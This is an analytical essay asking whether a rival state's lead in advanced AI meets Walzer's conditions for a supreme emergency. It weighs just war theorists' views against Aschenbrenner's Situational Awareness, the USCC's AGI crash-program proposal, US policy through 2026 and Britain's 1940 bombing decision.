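# Whether a rival state's lead in advanced AI meets the criteria for a supreme emergency

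## Walzer's two conditions for a supreme emergency

In the ethics of war, a supreme emergency is a danger to a political community so close and so terrible that the community may override moral limits it would otherwise have to respect. The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave the idea its standard form in 1977, using Britain's position after the fall of France as his chief example. Since 2024, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued along similar lines that free nations might not survive if an authoritarian state, in practice China, built the most advanced AI before the United States did. They mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human performance across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field.

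A country has a lead in AI when its best systems are more capable than anyone else's, and people usually measure the gap in months. The greater worry is that this lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so great that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. The emergency claim is that a rival state's lead in advanced AI, actual or expected, is a supreme emergency in Walzer's sense. Whether it is true depends on facts about AI and China, and on what a supreme emergency is, which philosophers have debated for nearly fifty years.

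### The rule that an emergency would override

Walzer works within just war theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a middle path between realism and pacifism. Realists keep morality out of foreign policy, pacifists reject all war, and just war theorists try to justify some wars while limiting them. The limits fall into two main groups. The first governs the justice of going to war. A state needs a just cause, which for most modern theorists means resistance to aggression, and the encyclopedia's earlier entry, *War* (2005), adds five further requirements: right intention, a public decision by the proper authority, war only as a last resort, some prospect of success, and benefits in proportion to the harm. The second governs the justice of conduct in war, and it binds aggressor and victim alike. Its central rule is noncombatant immunity, which forbids soldiers to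 attack civilians deliberately. Orend (2005), in *Is There a Supreme Emergency Exemption?*, quotes the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius as saying that not even God could change this rule. Orend thinks an exemption from it is probably the most controversial amendment ever proposed to just war theory.

### Imminence and nature

The phrase "supreme emergency" comes from Winston Churchill. Early in the Second World War, as First Lord of the Admiralty, he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to cut Germany off from Swedish iron ore, and he defended the plan by calling Britain's predicament a supreme emergency. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, thought the description premature, because the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle and the British were hoping for a quick victory more than they were trying to avoid defeat. The real emergency came some months later and took Churchill by surprise.

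Walzer nonetheless found an argument in the rhetoric, that some dangers go beyond the ordinary terrors of war and may call for the very acts that the rules of war forbid. He set two conditions for such a danger. It must be imminent (the imminence condition), and it must be "of an unusual and horrifying kind" (the nature condition). A danger has to meet both conditions, so one that is "close but not serious" or "serious but not close" does not qualify.

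People at war rarely agree on how serious a danger is, so they are tempted to judge an emergency only by how close the danger is. Walzer's example is the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who wrote in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has, whatever he may have promised. Walzer answers that statesmen talk this way whenever they expect to lose, and that losing can mean a minor change of borders, a loss of face for the leaders, heavy indemnities, a political reconstruction imposed from outside, the surrender of national independence, or the exile or murder of millions. A government may have its back to the wall in any of these cases, but only the worst might count as supreme emergencies, and Walzer does not say exactly where on the list those begin. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns outcomes between losing independence and losing millions of lives.

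Walzer uses Nazism as his reference case for the nature condition. A Nazi victory threatened much of Europe, but Walzer also considers whether a nation's leaders could override the rights of innocent people if a threat of that kind faced their nation alone. He concludes, "not without hesitation and worry", that they could, because international society has no higher values than the "survival and freedom" of political communities. Most of the later difficulty comes from that phrase, because a community can lose its freedom without its members being exterminated.

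The imminence condition is partly about time and partly about alternatives. Walzer writes that recognising a horrifying threat does not permit attacks on the innocent "so long as other means of fighting and winning are ...". He sets no time limit, and he has a separate test, sufficient threat, for when a state may strike first. Orend complains that "imminent" could mean weeks, days or hours, and leans towards a functional answer, in which the danger is imminent when the victim will lose and then suffer massacre unless it turns to exceptional measures. This answer favours the emergency claim more than a fixed time limit would, because if a lead in AI compounds as the leading systems help to build their successors, a lagging state might lose its last chance to catch up well before anyone came to harm.

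Walzer revised his definition in a later essay, *Emergency ethics* (excerpted in 2006). According to a sentence quoted from it in a *Dissent* review, a supreme emergency exists "when our deepest values and our collective survival are in ...". The imminence condition is unchanged, but the nature condition now covers both values and survival. Read strictly, the "and" requires a threat to both, which excludes a conquest that destroys a nation's institutions but leaves its people alive. Walzer reads it more broadly, because he thinks a community survives only if its way of life continues, which he calls its "ongoingness". On this reading, the end of self-government might count as a failure to survive, so a supreme emergency is easier to claim.

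The essay sets a higher standard of proof. A jury in a capital case looks for overwhelming certainty and would not convict on a 51 percent probability, and Walzer thinks a supreme emergency should overwhelm people in the same way. He adds that citizens should distrust leaders who are "too easily overwhelmed". In the earlier book, he describes the decision to bomb German cities as a wager that nobody could be sure of winning, but that wager is mainly about whether the forbidden measure is necessary and will work. Walzer tolerates a good deal of uncertainty about those questions, but much less about whether disaster is really at hand.

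### A rule with a threshold, and the guilt left over

A moral theory is deontological if it contains duties or rights that hold even when violating them would do more good than harm. Threshold deontology is the view that such rules hold until the consequences of keeping them become extreme. Coady (2018), in *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands*, cites Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" for the distinction between this position and both utilitarianism, on which consequences settle every case, and absolutism, on which they never override the rule. Under threshold deontology, a general may not kill a hundred civilians to save two hundred when the stakes are below the threshold, but once the stakes exceed it, consequences determine what is permitted.

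Walzer calls the reasoning that applies above the threshold the "utilitarianism of extremity". He limits it to extreme cases because he distrusts utilitarian calculation everywhere else. There is no agreed unit for the moral weight of a murder, and in wartime each side exaggerates its own benefit and discounts the enemy's loss until enemy lives have no positive value. Critics of threshold views ask why consequences should count for so much at the threshold and so little just short of it. Walzer says that he cannot reconcile the two ways of thinking and that their opposition is a feature of moral life.

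The nature condition depends on the kind of harm that defeat would bring, not on the number of deaths, as Walzer's discussion of Hiroshima shows. President Truman's military advisers thought that invading Japan might cause as many as a million more American casualties, with much higher Japanese losses. Walzer still denies that the United States faced a supreme emergency in 1945, because Japan had never threatened peace and freedom as the Nazis had. So an estimate of how many people a war over AI might kill would not by itself satisfy the nature condition.

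An act justified by a supreme emergency is still wrong. According to Coady, in *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Walzer took the term "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre and used it for cases in which a political leader does what he ought to do and still does wrong. The civilians whose rights a government overrides keep those rights in full, and the leader who gave the order is guilty. So even if a rival's lead in AI did qualify as a supreme emergency, the measures this justified would not become ordinary acceptable policy.

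### Four readings of what is at stake

The philosopher Igor Primoratz (2010) noted in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that Walzer promises a single standard but describes the stakes in four different ways across his writings. The stakes range from grand to modest, and a rival's lead in AI would have to threaten something different under each description.

| What is at stake | Primoratz's judgement | What a rival's AI lead would have to threaten |
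|---|---|---|
| Morality itself | Unintelligible | The end of moral life among human beings |
| The extermination or enslavement of many peoples | A stronger case than a threat to one people | Mass killing or enslavement across several countries |
| The extermination or enslavement of one people | Right about extermination, too loose about enslavement | The killing or enslavement of a single nation |
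| The survival and freedom of a political community | Ambiguous, and too weak if it means independence | The loss of self-government, with the people alive and in their homes |

Primoratz rejects the reading about morality itself because people go on thinking and acting morally in the worst conditions, as both inmates and guards did in Nazi and Soviet camps. He objects to "survival and freedom" because the phrase covers two different things. It can mean that an enemy will exterminate or enslave a people, which adds nothing to the reading above it in the table, or that a state will lose its independence. Some states have no moral legitimacy, and the world may be better without them. Primoratz thinks that even the loss of a legitimate state, however deplorable, does not justify the wholesale killing of civilians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of terrorism describes losing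 independence as at most a political disaster, not a moral one.

"Enslavement" is also ambiguous. It can mean ancient slavery, what the Nazis planned for Eastern Europe, or the milder oppression that Cold War speakers meant by "enslaved nations". Primoratz ranks all of these below extermination because people would generally prefer them to death and because the enslaved can hope to be freed one day. His own "moral disaster" view therefore covers only two dangers, the extermination of an entire people and its violent expulsion from its land. Walzer mentions exile only in passing, in his list of what defeat can bring. Primoratz lists expulsion separately because a people can hardly maintain its way of life without a homeland.

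The choice of reading largely determines whether a rival's lead in AI could qualify. Such a rival might use its systems to disable other countries' weapons, dictate their foreign policy and choose their governments, while killing few people and expelling none. If the standard is a threat to the survival and freedom of a political community, this danger is of the required kind. If the standard is the extermination or enslavement of a people, it qualifies only when the domination is harsh enough to count as slavery. On Primoratz's own view it does not qualify at all, and calling it a supreme emergency would require evidence that the rival meant to kill or drive out a people.

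AI might weaken Primoratz's case for ranking enslavement below extermination, which rests partly on the fact that enslavement can end. Those who worry about lock-in, in which a set of rulers or values becomes permanent or nearly so, fear that AI could keep enslavement from ending, for instance by letting a regime watch everyone and do without the soldiers and officials who might otherwise turn against it. If they are right, that half of Primoratz's argument against counting enslavement fails, though his other point, that people would rather live under oppression than die, still stands.

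Primoratz also adds a third condition to Walzer's two. Attacking civilians must avert the danger when nothing else would, and the reasons for thinking so must be very strong. He thinks Walzer's talk of a wager is too lenient toward the gambler, who is staking other people's lives. This third condition limits what a state may do in an emergency but doesn't determine whether one exists.

### An excuse, or no exemption at all

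Orend believes that supreme emergencies happen. He lists Turkish Armenians in the First World War, European Jews in the early 1940s and Rwandan Tutsis in the 1990s among the communities that faced one. But he denies that an emergency makes it right to kill the innocent. Suppose that A tries to murder B, and B grabs a bystander, C, to use as a shield. B does C a grave wrong, but we might still excuse B if terror had left him barely able to choose. Orend thinks a state in a supreme emergency is in a similar position, because every option open to it is wrong and its leaders will do what they must to survive. He thinks the leaders deserve to be excused afterwards and owe the world a full account, but that their acts are not justified.

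Primoratz replies that governments do not decide like this. Committees meet, read papers and compare alternatives, and colleagues would remove a minister who acted in blind terror. Churchill's government knew what it was doing. The reply is even stronger against anyone who would excuse drastic measures over AI, because programs that take years to plan and build leave plenty of time to think.

Orend's remarks about the United States matter more to the emergency claim than his theory of excuses does. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some Americans spoke as though their country were in a supreme emergency. Orend disagreed because the country was not close to military defeat. He could imagine the United States facing a supreme emergency only if an enemy had enough weapons of mass destruction to devastate the whole country, and he expected the communities that actually faced one to be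 small and weak. A defender of the emergency claim has to argue that superintelligence, like those weapons, could bring down even the strongest state.

C. A. J. Coady goes further than Orend and would abolish the exemption. Walzer reserves it for states, but Coady argues that insurgents may also fight for a political community and that large corporations are central to many people's lives. If all of these may plead supreme emergency, the plea loses the rarity that made it believable. According to a review in *Dissent*, he also finds the idea "too elastic" because it leaves a great deal to each party's own view of its peril.

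The American philosopher Stephen Nathanson reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. In Primoratz's account, Nathanson separates a broad idea of supreme emergency, a threat to everything decent in our lives, from a narrow one, the extermination or enslavement of a nation. The broad idea is useless as a guide, because almost anyone who is afraid can sincerely invoke it. Many Americans felt such a threat after September 11, and Osama bin Laden's supporters probably felt one from the United States. The narrow idea is clear, but Nathanson does not think Britain met it even in 1940, and people facing lesser disasters will not accept so strict a standard. Nathanson (2010), in *The supreme emergency exception*, adds that Walzer condemns all terrorism yet approves the early bombing of German cities, which fits Walzer's own definition of terrorism. Nathanson proposes a rule without exceptions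 because he thinks it will save more lives over time than one that frightened governments can interpret for themselves.

There are decent answers to much of this. Primoratz grants the point about states and speaks of peoples instead, so that a stateless people has the same standing as a recognised government. He keeps the narrow idea of a supreme emergency and is willing to give up Britain as an example if it doesn't meet it. In reply to the slippery-slope objection, he asks what one would say to a people facing extermination whose only way to save themselves was forbidden. The risk that others might later abuse the precedent does not seem a good moral reason to tell them to accept their fate. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, also takes seriously the complaint that absolute immunity is unrealistic and unreasonable in such a case. Lund (2011),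 in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer directly, arguing that the doctrine is "tightly cabined" and consistent with the rest of his thought.

These answers do not remove the worry about elasticity, at least for AI. People can easily apply words like "freedom", "values" and "way of life" to a technological race, and those who do may be motivated by budgets, contracts or elections. This is a reason either to read the stakes narrowly or to require unusually good evidence if they are read broadly, though it does not show that the emergency claim is false.

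The American political philosopher John Rawls accepted the exemption in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), and Orend thinks he merely copied it from Walzer. But Rawls ties it to a theory of well-ordered societies, which respect basic human rights and do not wage aggressive war, and allows only them to appeal to it. Like Walzer, he denied that the United States was in a supreme emergency in August 1945, when it had just won in Europe and Japan was close to defeat. Rawls's version partly suits the emergency claim about AI, whose supporters see themselves as defending free societies against an authoritarian one. But it is awkward for them that the country they want to protect is among the most powerful on earth, as it was in 1945.

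The restriction to decent societies also answers Waldron's (2020) question, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, of whether our enemies could use Walzer's idea too. If losing one's independence to a rival with superintelligence is a supreme emergency, Chinese leaders can say the same about an American lead, and each side's effort to escape its own emergency creates one for the other. Rawls would reject the Chinese version of the argument because of the regime that makes it. A narrow reading of the stakes would instead require that each government truly expect the other to exterminate or enslave its people. That test treats both sides alike and may well rule out both claims.

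Waldron also asks whether a supreme emergency must threaten a whole civilization or only a society. He concludes that Walzer was thinking aloud about what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes are so high that the conditions that make ordinary restraint workable break down. On this reading, Walzer was not proposing an amendment to the laws of war.

### The emergency claim in premises

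Walzer wrote about conduct within a war already under way, and the question about AI is only whether the danger qualifies, whatever it might then permit. Set out in steps, the emergency claim is this:

1. **The lead.** An authoritarian rival has a lead in AGI or superintelligence, or will soon have one. This premise must help to meet the imminence condition, and a lead that might appear at some point in the coming decades would not do.
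2. **The advantage.** The lead would give the rival a decisive strategic advantage. Both conditions depend on this premise: without such an advantage the rival could not do the worst things that people fear, and the time it would take to gain one affects how close the danger is.
3. **The use.** The rival would use its advantage to do something far worse to other communities than ordinary military defeat does. This premise must meet the nature condition, and how much it has to establish depends on which of the four readings one accepts.
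4. **The closing window.** The danger is so near that ordinary means, such as research, alliances and deterrence, cannot be relied on to stop it in time. This premise completes the case for imminence.

If all four are true, a rival's lead is a supreme emergency. But if each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 percent, far below the certainty that Walzer's jury would want. A defender of the claim can answer that nobody should wait for certainty before acting on a 41 percent chance of subjugation. That is a good argument for ordinary precautions, which a state can justify without a supreme emergency.

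## The calls for an American AGI crash program in 2024 and 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has given the fullest public defence of these premises, though he never mentions Walzer. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on how soon AGI might come and what governments should do about it. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that the United States must reach superintelligence before China does. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China, called for a crash program to build AGI. Critics often treat the two proposals as one, but Aschenbrenner argues for much that the commission leaves out.

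### From superintelligence to the survival of the free world

Aschenbrenner starts with how fast superintelligence could do research. He pictures it as billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, working day and night. If they worked on weapons, they might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, an army that began with horses and rifles would have modern tanks within a couple of years, and supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later.

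Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, at least matched the American-led coalition in numbers, and had plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition's technology was twenty to thirty years ahead, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights. The ground war lasted a hundred hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

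Aschenbrenner's conversion roughly works on his own assumptions. If a century of progress takes a decade, each year of lead is worth ten years at the old pace, and two or three years would reproduce the gap of 1991. But a two-month lead would be worth less than two years at the old pace. His claim that months might be enough relies on a faster "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems so quickly that a few months separate roughly human-level machines from ones that could shut down an opposing military by hacking it.

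The Gulf War is good evidence for the premise that a technological lead can produce a lopsided victory, but it doesn't support the premise about how the victor will use that advantage. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and then stopped, leaving Saddam Hussein's government in power. That outcome is near the mild end of Walzer's list of what losing can mean. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and a country that has them can make its own conquest too dangerous to attempt, even if its army is badly outclassed.

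Aschenbrenner responds to this difficulty by arguing that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence as well. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage the weapons in place, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains that this would require a sudden leap in military capability, because other states could match gradual growth through their own projects, and that the leap would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and that other analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived.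 Much of Aschenbrenner's case depends on being able to disarm a nuclear power, but he only sketches ways to do it and doesn't show that they would work against one that saw the attempt coming and had time to hide or multiply its weapons.

His premise about the rival's lead is a conditional forecast. By his account, Chinese models in mid-2024 were at best level with those of second-tier American labs. He expected this to change once the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "wakes up to AGI". China could already make adequate chips, and in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. It could also steal the key algorithms, or a finished system, from American companies whose security he thought very poor.

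On the nature condition, Aschenbrenner worries about conquest abroad and about robot police and AI informers making a dictator's rule permanent at home. He says the race will decide "whether freedom and democracy can survive for the next century and beyond". This corresponds to the loosest of the usable readings that Primoratz found in Walzer, the survival and freedom of political communities. Aschenbrenner also mentions biological weapons that could kill everyone outside one ethnic group, which would satisfy even the narrowest reading. But he presents them as something the technology might allow and doesn't attribute such a plan to any government.

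When he considers what China would do with its advantage, Aschenbrenner admits, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP". He points instead to the party's record, including the tens of millions who died under Mao, the camps for Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan. He allows that the party might act responsibly abroad and leave other countries alone. The record is a very good reason not to want to live under such a government, but it mostly concerns people whom the party already rules or claims as its own. The nature condition requires some view of what the party would do to everyone else, and Aschenbrenner asserts such a view more than he argues for it.

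Aschenbrenner's treatment of imminence has a similar gap. He expects AGI around 2027 and insists that every month matters. But he also writes, "The US has a lead. We just have to keep it", and proposes to keep it by securing the labs, building the data centres at home, and working with the armed forces. Walzer permits extraordinary measures only when no other means of winning are available, and these means are available and lawful. Aschenbrenner could reply that they would not stay available for long, since he expected the key secrets to leak within 12 to 24 months. That is a reason to use the ordinary means quickly, but it does not show that they had already failed.

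### The commission's recommendation

The first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's annual report, is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to ..." AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The list of recommendations on its website has "usurp" instead of "surpass". A machine that beats the best human minds at everything is closer to superintelligence than to AGI as most people use the term, so the definition leaves unclear when the race would end.

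Two measures would have started the program. Congress would let the executive branch sign broad, multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would fund those contracts. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority in the system that puts urgent defence orders ahead of others.

The chapter contains much evidence about Chinese technology but almost none about AGI. The commission mentions AGI only when it recommends racing to it, and it cites no evidence that China had a program to get there first. It documents an American lead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. An industry think tank estimated that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Engineers and executives thought that China's generative models trailed by at least a year, and the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba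 put the gap at two years or more. Some analysts, however, held that a few Chinese systems had matched GPT-4 on certain measures by mid-2024. The commission also thought that censorship might hold Chinese models back.

Its evidence on military AI is about ordinary weapons and intelligence. In a sample of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, 119 were directly related to AI, most of them for autonomous vehicles, surveillance and logistics. The commission feared that such systems could help China find American forces quickly in a war over Taiwan. Such a war would be a catastrophe, but a faster way of finding ships is a familiar kind of military danger, usually met with deterrence and countermeasures.

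The commission writes that the country with the lead will "tip the balance of power in its favor" and enjoy the economic benefits for decades. It worries that Chinese success would weaken deterrence in the Pacific and make American industries dependent on Chinese suppliers. These claims are about which state is the most powerful. The commission does not argue that the United States might cease to govern itself. The written report alone therefore does not address the nature condition, and its evidence on imminence suggests that the danger is not imminent.

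In interviews the commissioners went further. Jacob Helberg, also an adviser to the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The story, carried by ThePrint, described the commission as known for hawkish proposals. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, told Axios (2025) that Americans should assume China may surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it has pulled ahead. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just impressed the industry with a new model, which made this advice somewhat more persuasive.

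Kuiken's assumption is sensible for planning budgets, but it can't be used to test for an emergency because its result is the same every year, whatever China is doing. Kuiken also asks Congress to act before there is any evidence, whereas Walzer requires the evidence to be overwhelming.

Katzke and Futerman, writing a month after the report, thought the case for a crash program was gaining influence but had not yet changed policy much. Most people in Washington still wanted a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. They also criticized the case on its own premises. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China and Russia would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished. Hurried developers would be more likely to lose control of what they built. Whoever controlled the system at home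 would have more power than democratic checks could contain, so the program might end the self-government it was meant to protect.

If this objection is right, a Chinese lead could still be as dangerous as Aschenbrenner thinks, but racing would be the wrong response. Katzke and Futerman prefer an international agreement not to build superintelligence, and believe inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. Aschenbrenner had already called hopes for a safety treaty fanciful, because either side could gain a decisive edge by secretly starting a crash program.

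### Spending, safety rules and coercion

Much of what these proposals ask for would be lawful and ordinary even without an emergency. A government may fund research, buy computers and sign contracts for the same reasons it funds anything else, and critics can object that the money would be wasted. Even in the Manhattan Project, building an atomic bomb violated nobody's immunity from attack, and Walzer's objection is to dropping it on a city.

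| Request | Situational Awareness | USCC | Does it need an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and speed | Large data centres at home, tighter lab security, work for the military | Multiyear contracts and top priority for supplies | No |
| Relaxed safety rules | No; wants a lead long enough to slow down | No AI safety measures among its recommendations | Only if the added risk to other people is grave |
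| Coercion of a rival | A deal offered from a position of strength | Limits on some Chinese imports and investors | Not for trade limits; armed attack needs its own justification |

Safety rules are the hardest of these to classify. Scrapping a reporting form is a routine decision, even if a bad one. Releasing a system that its makers think might kill a great many people is more serious, because those at risk include foreigners and bystanders who have not agreed to the risk. That resembles what Walzer calls a wager with other people's lives, and a government would need an extraordinary reason to make it.

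Aschenbrenner doesn't ask for this. He argues for a lead largely because it would buy time. A country two years ahead could pause for six months to check that its systems were under control, or spend much of its computing power on safety research, whereas one with a two-month lead would rush. The commissioners had less to say. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken answered that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, and that there were "definitely risks along the way" that people would have to confront. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, was more worried about complacency than about light regulation. Neither claimed that a Chinese lead would justify a serious risk of catastrophe, but they had no plan for avoiding one.

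Coercive measures range from refusing to sell chips to bombing data centers. The commission recommended mild ones, such as a ban on certain Chinese robots and batteries and a rule to keep Chinese investors off the boards of American technology companies. Aschenbrenner goes a little further. He wants the democracies to use their lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, and then to offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if it accepts limits on dangerous technology. He also predicts that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous" while several countries are racing, but he presents this as a danger and does not recommend striking first.

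So neither Aschenbrenner nor the commission needed a supreme emergency to justify what they proposed. The emergency language in *Situational Awareness* shows how much Aschenbrenner thinks is at stake, and it may well persuade readers to spend more. The risk is that someone else will later use the same premises to defend measures that only a supreme emergency could justify.

### Policy from 2025 to late 2026

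Officials under President Biden came closest to accepting the whole argument. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the lobbying published by the AI news site Transformer, describes three ideas that spread among them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022: AGI would come soon, it would come suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Their main instrument was restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. These began in October 2022, before Aschenbrenner or the commission had written about a crash program, so neither was responsible for them.

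President Trump continued the AI race but changed its purpose. On his first day in office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's senior AI adviser, said DeepSeek's new model proved Trump right, because the order had held back American companies with no consideration of whether China would do the same. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres, pressure on the states not to regulate, and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Department of Defense.

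This is a program of spending, speed and lighter rules, and several of its backers rejected the premise that would have made it an emergency. According to Transformer, Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". That verdict looks premature, since by late 2026 Rendall and colleagues reported that many people expected AGI within a decade and that a few thought it had already arrived. Sacks defined winning as the world running on American technology, and he argued that it was better for Chinese AI to use American chips than for China to learn to make its own. A government that expected a Chinese lead to end American independence would probably not reason that way.

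In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, much as the commission had done a year earlier. However, the mission aims to speed up progress in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and materials, not to build AGI before China.

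The commission's emphasis also shifted. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper it published in March, attributed China's advantage to the industrial data that Chinese factories produce as they adopt AI, and warned that controls on training chips might not prevent that advantage. In August the commission published a report on how China treats data as a national asset. Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI program and was by then vice chair, told Reuters that the most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026) on the Chinese news site Guancha. Topics in the commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include data as "assets and ammunition" and the AI "tech stack", the layers of chips, software and models that AI needs. The report made 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) described its focus as AI, chips and data security.

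Members of Congress continued to talk about AI as a race. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* that members of both parties supported keeping the American lead at a hearing in June 2026. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that American businesses were widely adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committee cited the precedent of Huawei, the Chinese company whose cheap telecoms equipment spread through American networks before Washington decided to pay for its removal. It feared dependence, hidden security flaws and a costly clean-up. These problems can do real harm, but Congress can deal with them through procurement rules, testing and an American alternative, roughly as the committee recommended.

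By then the emergency language had mostly become slogans. Rendall and colleagues record that Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This fits any view of what losing would mean, from a smaller share of the software market to the end of the republic. When officials specified the losses they had in mind, they spoke of markets, technical standards and supply chains. These are at most losses of primacy, well short of what Walzer's nature condition covers.

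### What it means that the alarm had sponsors

Transformer lists many people who gained from the story of an AI race with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, warned of China while winning defence contracts, one of them worth up to $10 billion. Opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing said in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's suggestions to the Trump administration for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal. Shortly after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

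An older episode is more damaging because it involves a factual claim. According to Transformer, which cites the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of public dollars to match it. This was seven years before the commission proposed an American crash program. One official later concluded that the warning "was just being used as a sales pitch".

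The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with Transformer's writer on a paper about this lobbying, calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks it misdescribes China but might come true if each government speeds up because it believes the other already has. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology whom the commission had cited as an expert, makes a similar case in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in the Cairo Review in 2025. He says American policy rests on a hypothetical advantage, with "only speculative timing and implications", and ignores the benefits AI could bring to both countries. His greatest fear is that as each side approaches something that might be AGI, neither will know how close the other is, and one may attack data centres or move against Taiwan to be safe. Triolo also notes that Dario Amodei, who now runs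 Anthropic, warned in 2017 that an AI race with China could create a "perfect storm" for safety disasters, and later became a prominent advocate of winning it.

Defenders of the emergency claim have a good answer to part of this. People with money at stake are sometimes right, and Transformer grants that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Someone who believed that AI would need vast amounts of electricity would buy shares in power companies, so Aschenbrenner's fund is weak evidence of bad faith. The other side has interests too. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls export controls misguided. Transformer's own main funder also paid for research centres that, by the site's account, helped to shape Biden's controls. Almost everyone in the debate has some interest in it, so having one can't be enough to refute a view.

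But a speaker's interests do affect how much weight a warning deserves when readers cannot check it. They can check an argument like Aschenbrenner's about submarines and interceptors, whatever he owns. A private assurance that China has a secret program has to be taken on trust, and it is weak evidence if the person giving it would have said the same thing whether or not the program existed. Altman reportedly gave such an assurance in 2017, and Helberg's claim in 2024 was not much better, since the commission's long report contained nothing to back it up. Walzer's warning about leaders who are too easily overwhelmed applies more strongly to those who stand to gain from the alarm.

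The critics' main factual point is that China has not been racing to AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to this before a House committee in April 2026 (Chan, 2026), and Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear bent on superintelligence. This evidence seriously weakens Helberg's claim, which was about the present. It does less damage to Aschenbrenner's, because he predicted that Beijing would begin to race once it understood what AGI could do, and he can say that it may still do so. But the danger he describes depends on a decision that Beijing has not yet made, which makes it much harder to call imminent.

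## Britain in 1940–42, and whether an authoritarian AI rival compares with Nazi Germany

Walzer examines one real emergency that he thinks justified attacks on civilians. It began when France fell in the summer of 1940 and was over by the summer of 1942. Few people would deny that China is dangerous, but the nature condition has much more to do with whether it resembles the Germany of those years, which is harder to judge.

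### The decision to bomb German cities

By the end of June 1940 Germany had conquered Poland, Denmark, Norway, the Low Countries and France. The Soviet Union had a pact with Hitler, the United States was neutral, and the British army had left most of its heavy equipment at Dunkirk. Churchill had warned that a German victory would be fatal to Britain and to the independence of every small country in Europe, a warning Walzer calls "the exact truth".

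Britain had few ways of striking back. Its army could not return to the Continent, and its bombers could not survive over Germany in daylight. *Reaping the Whirlwind*, Cox's short history of Bomber Command, describes a raid of December 1939 in which 22 aircraft set out to attack warships at Wilhelmshaven. German fighters shot down twelve of them, and three more landed damaged beyond repair. The government did not then let its crews bomb German soil, because it feared starting a contest it would lose. It changed its mind after Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, and the bombers began flying at night to look for oil plants and other industrial targets in the Ruhr.

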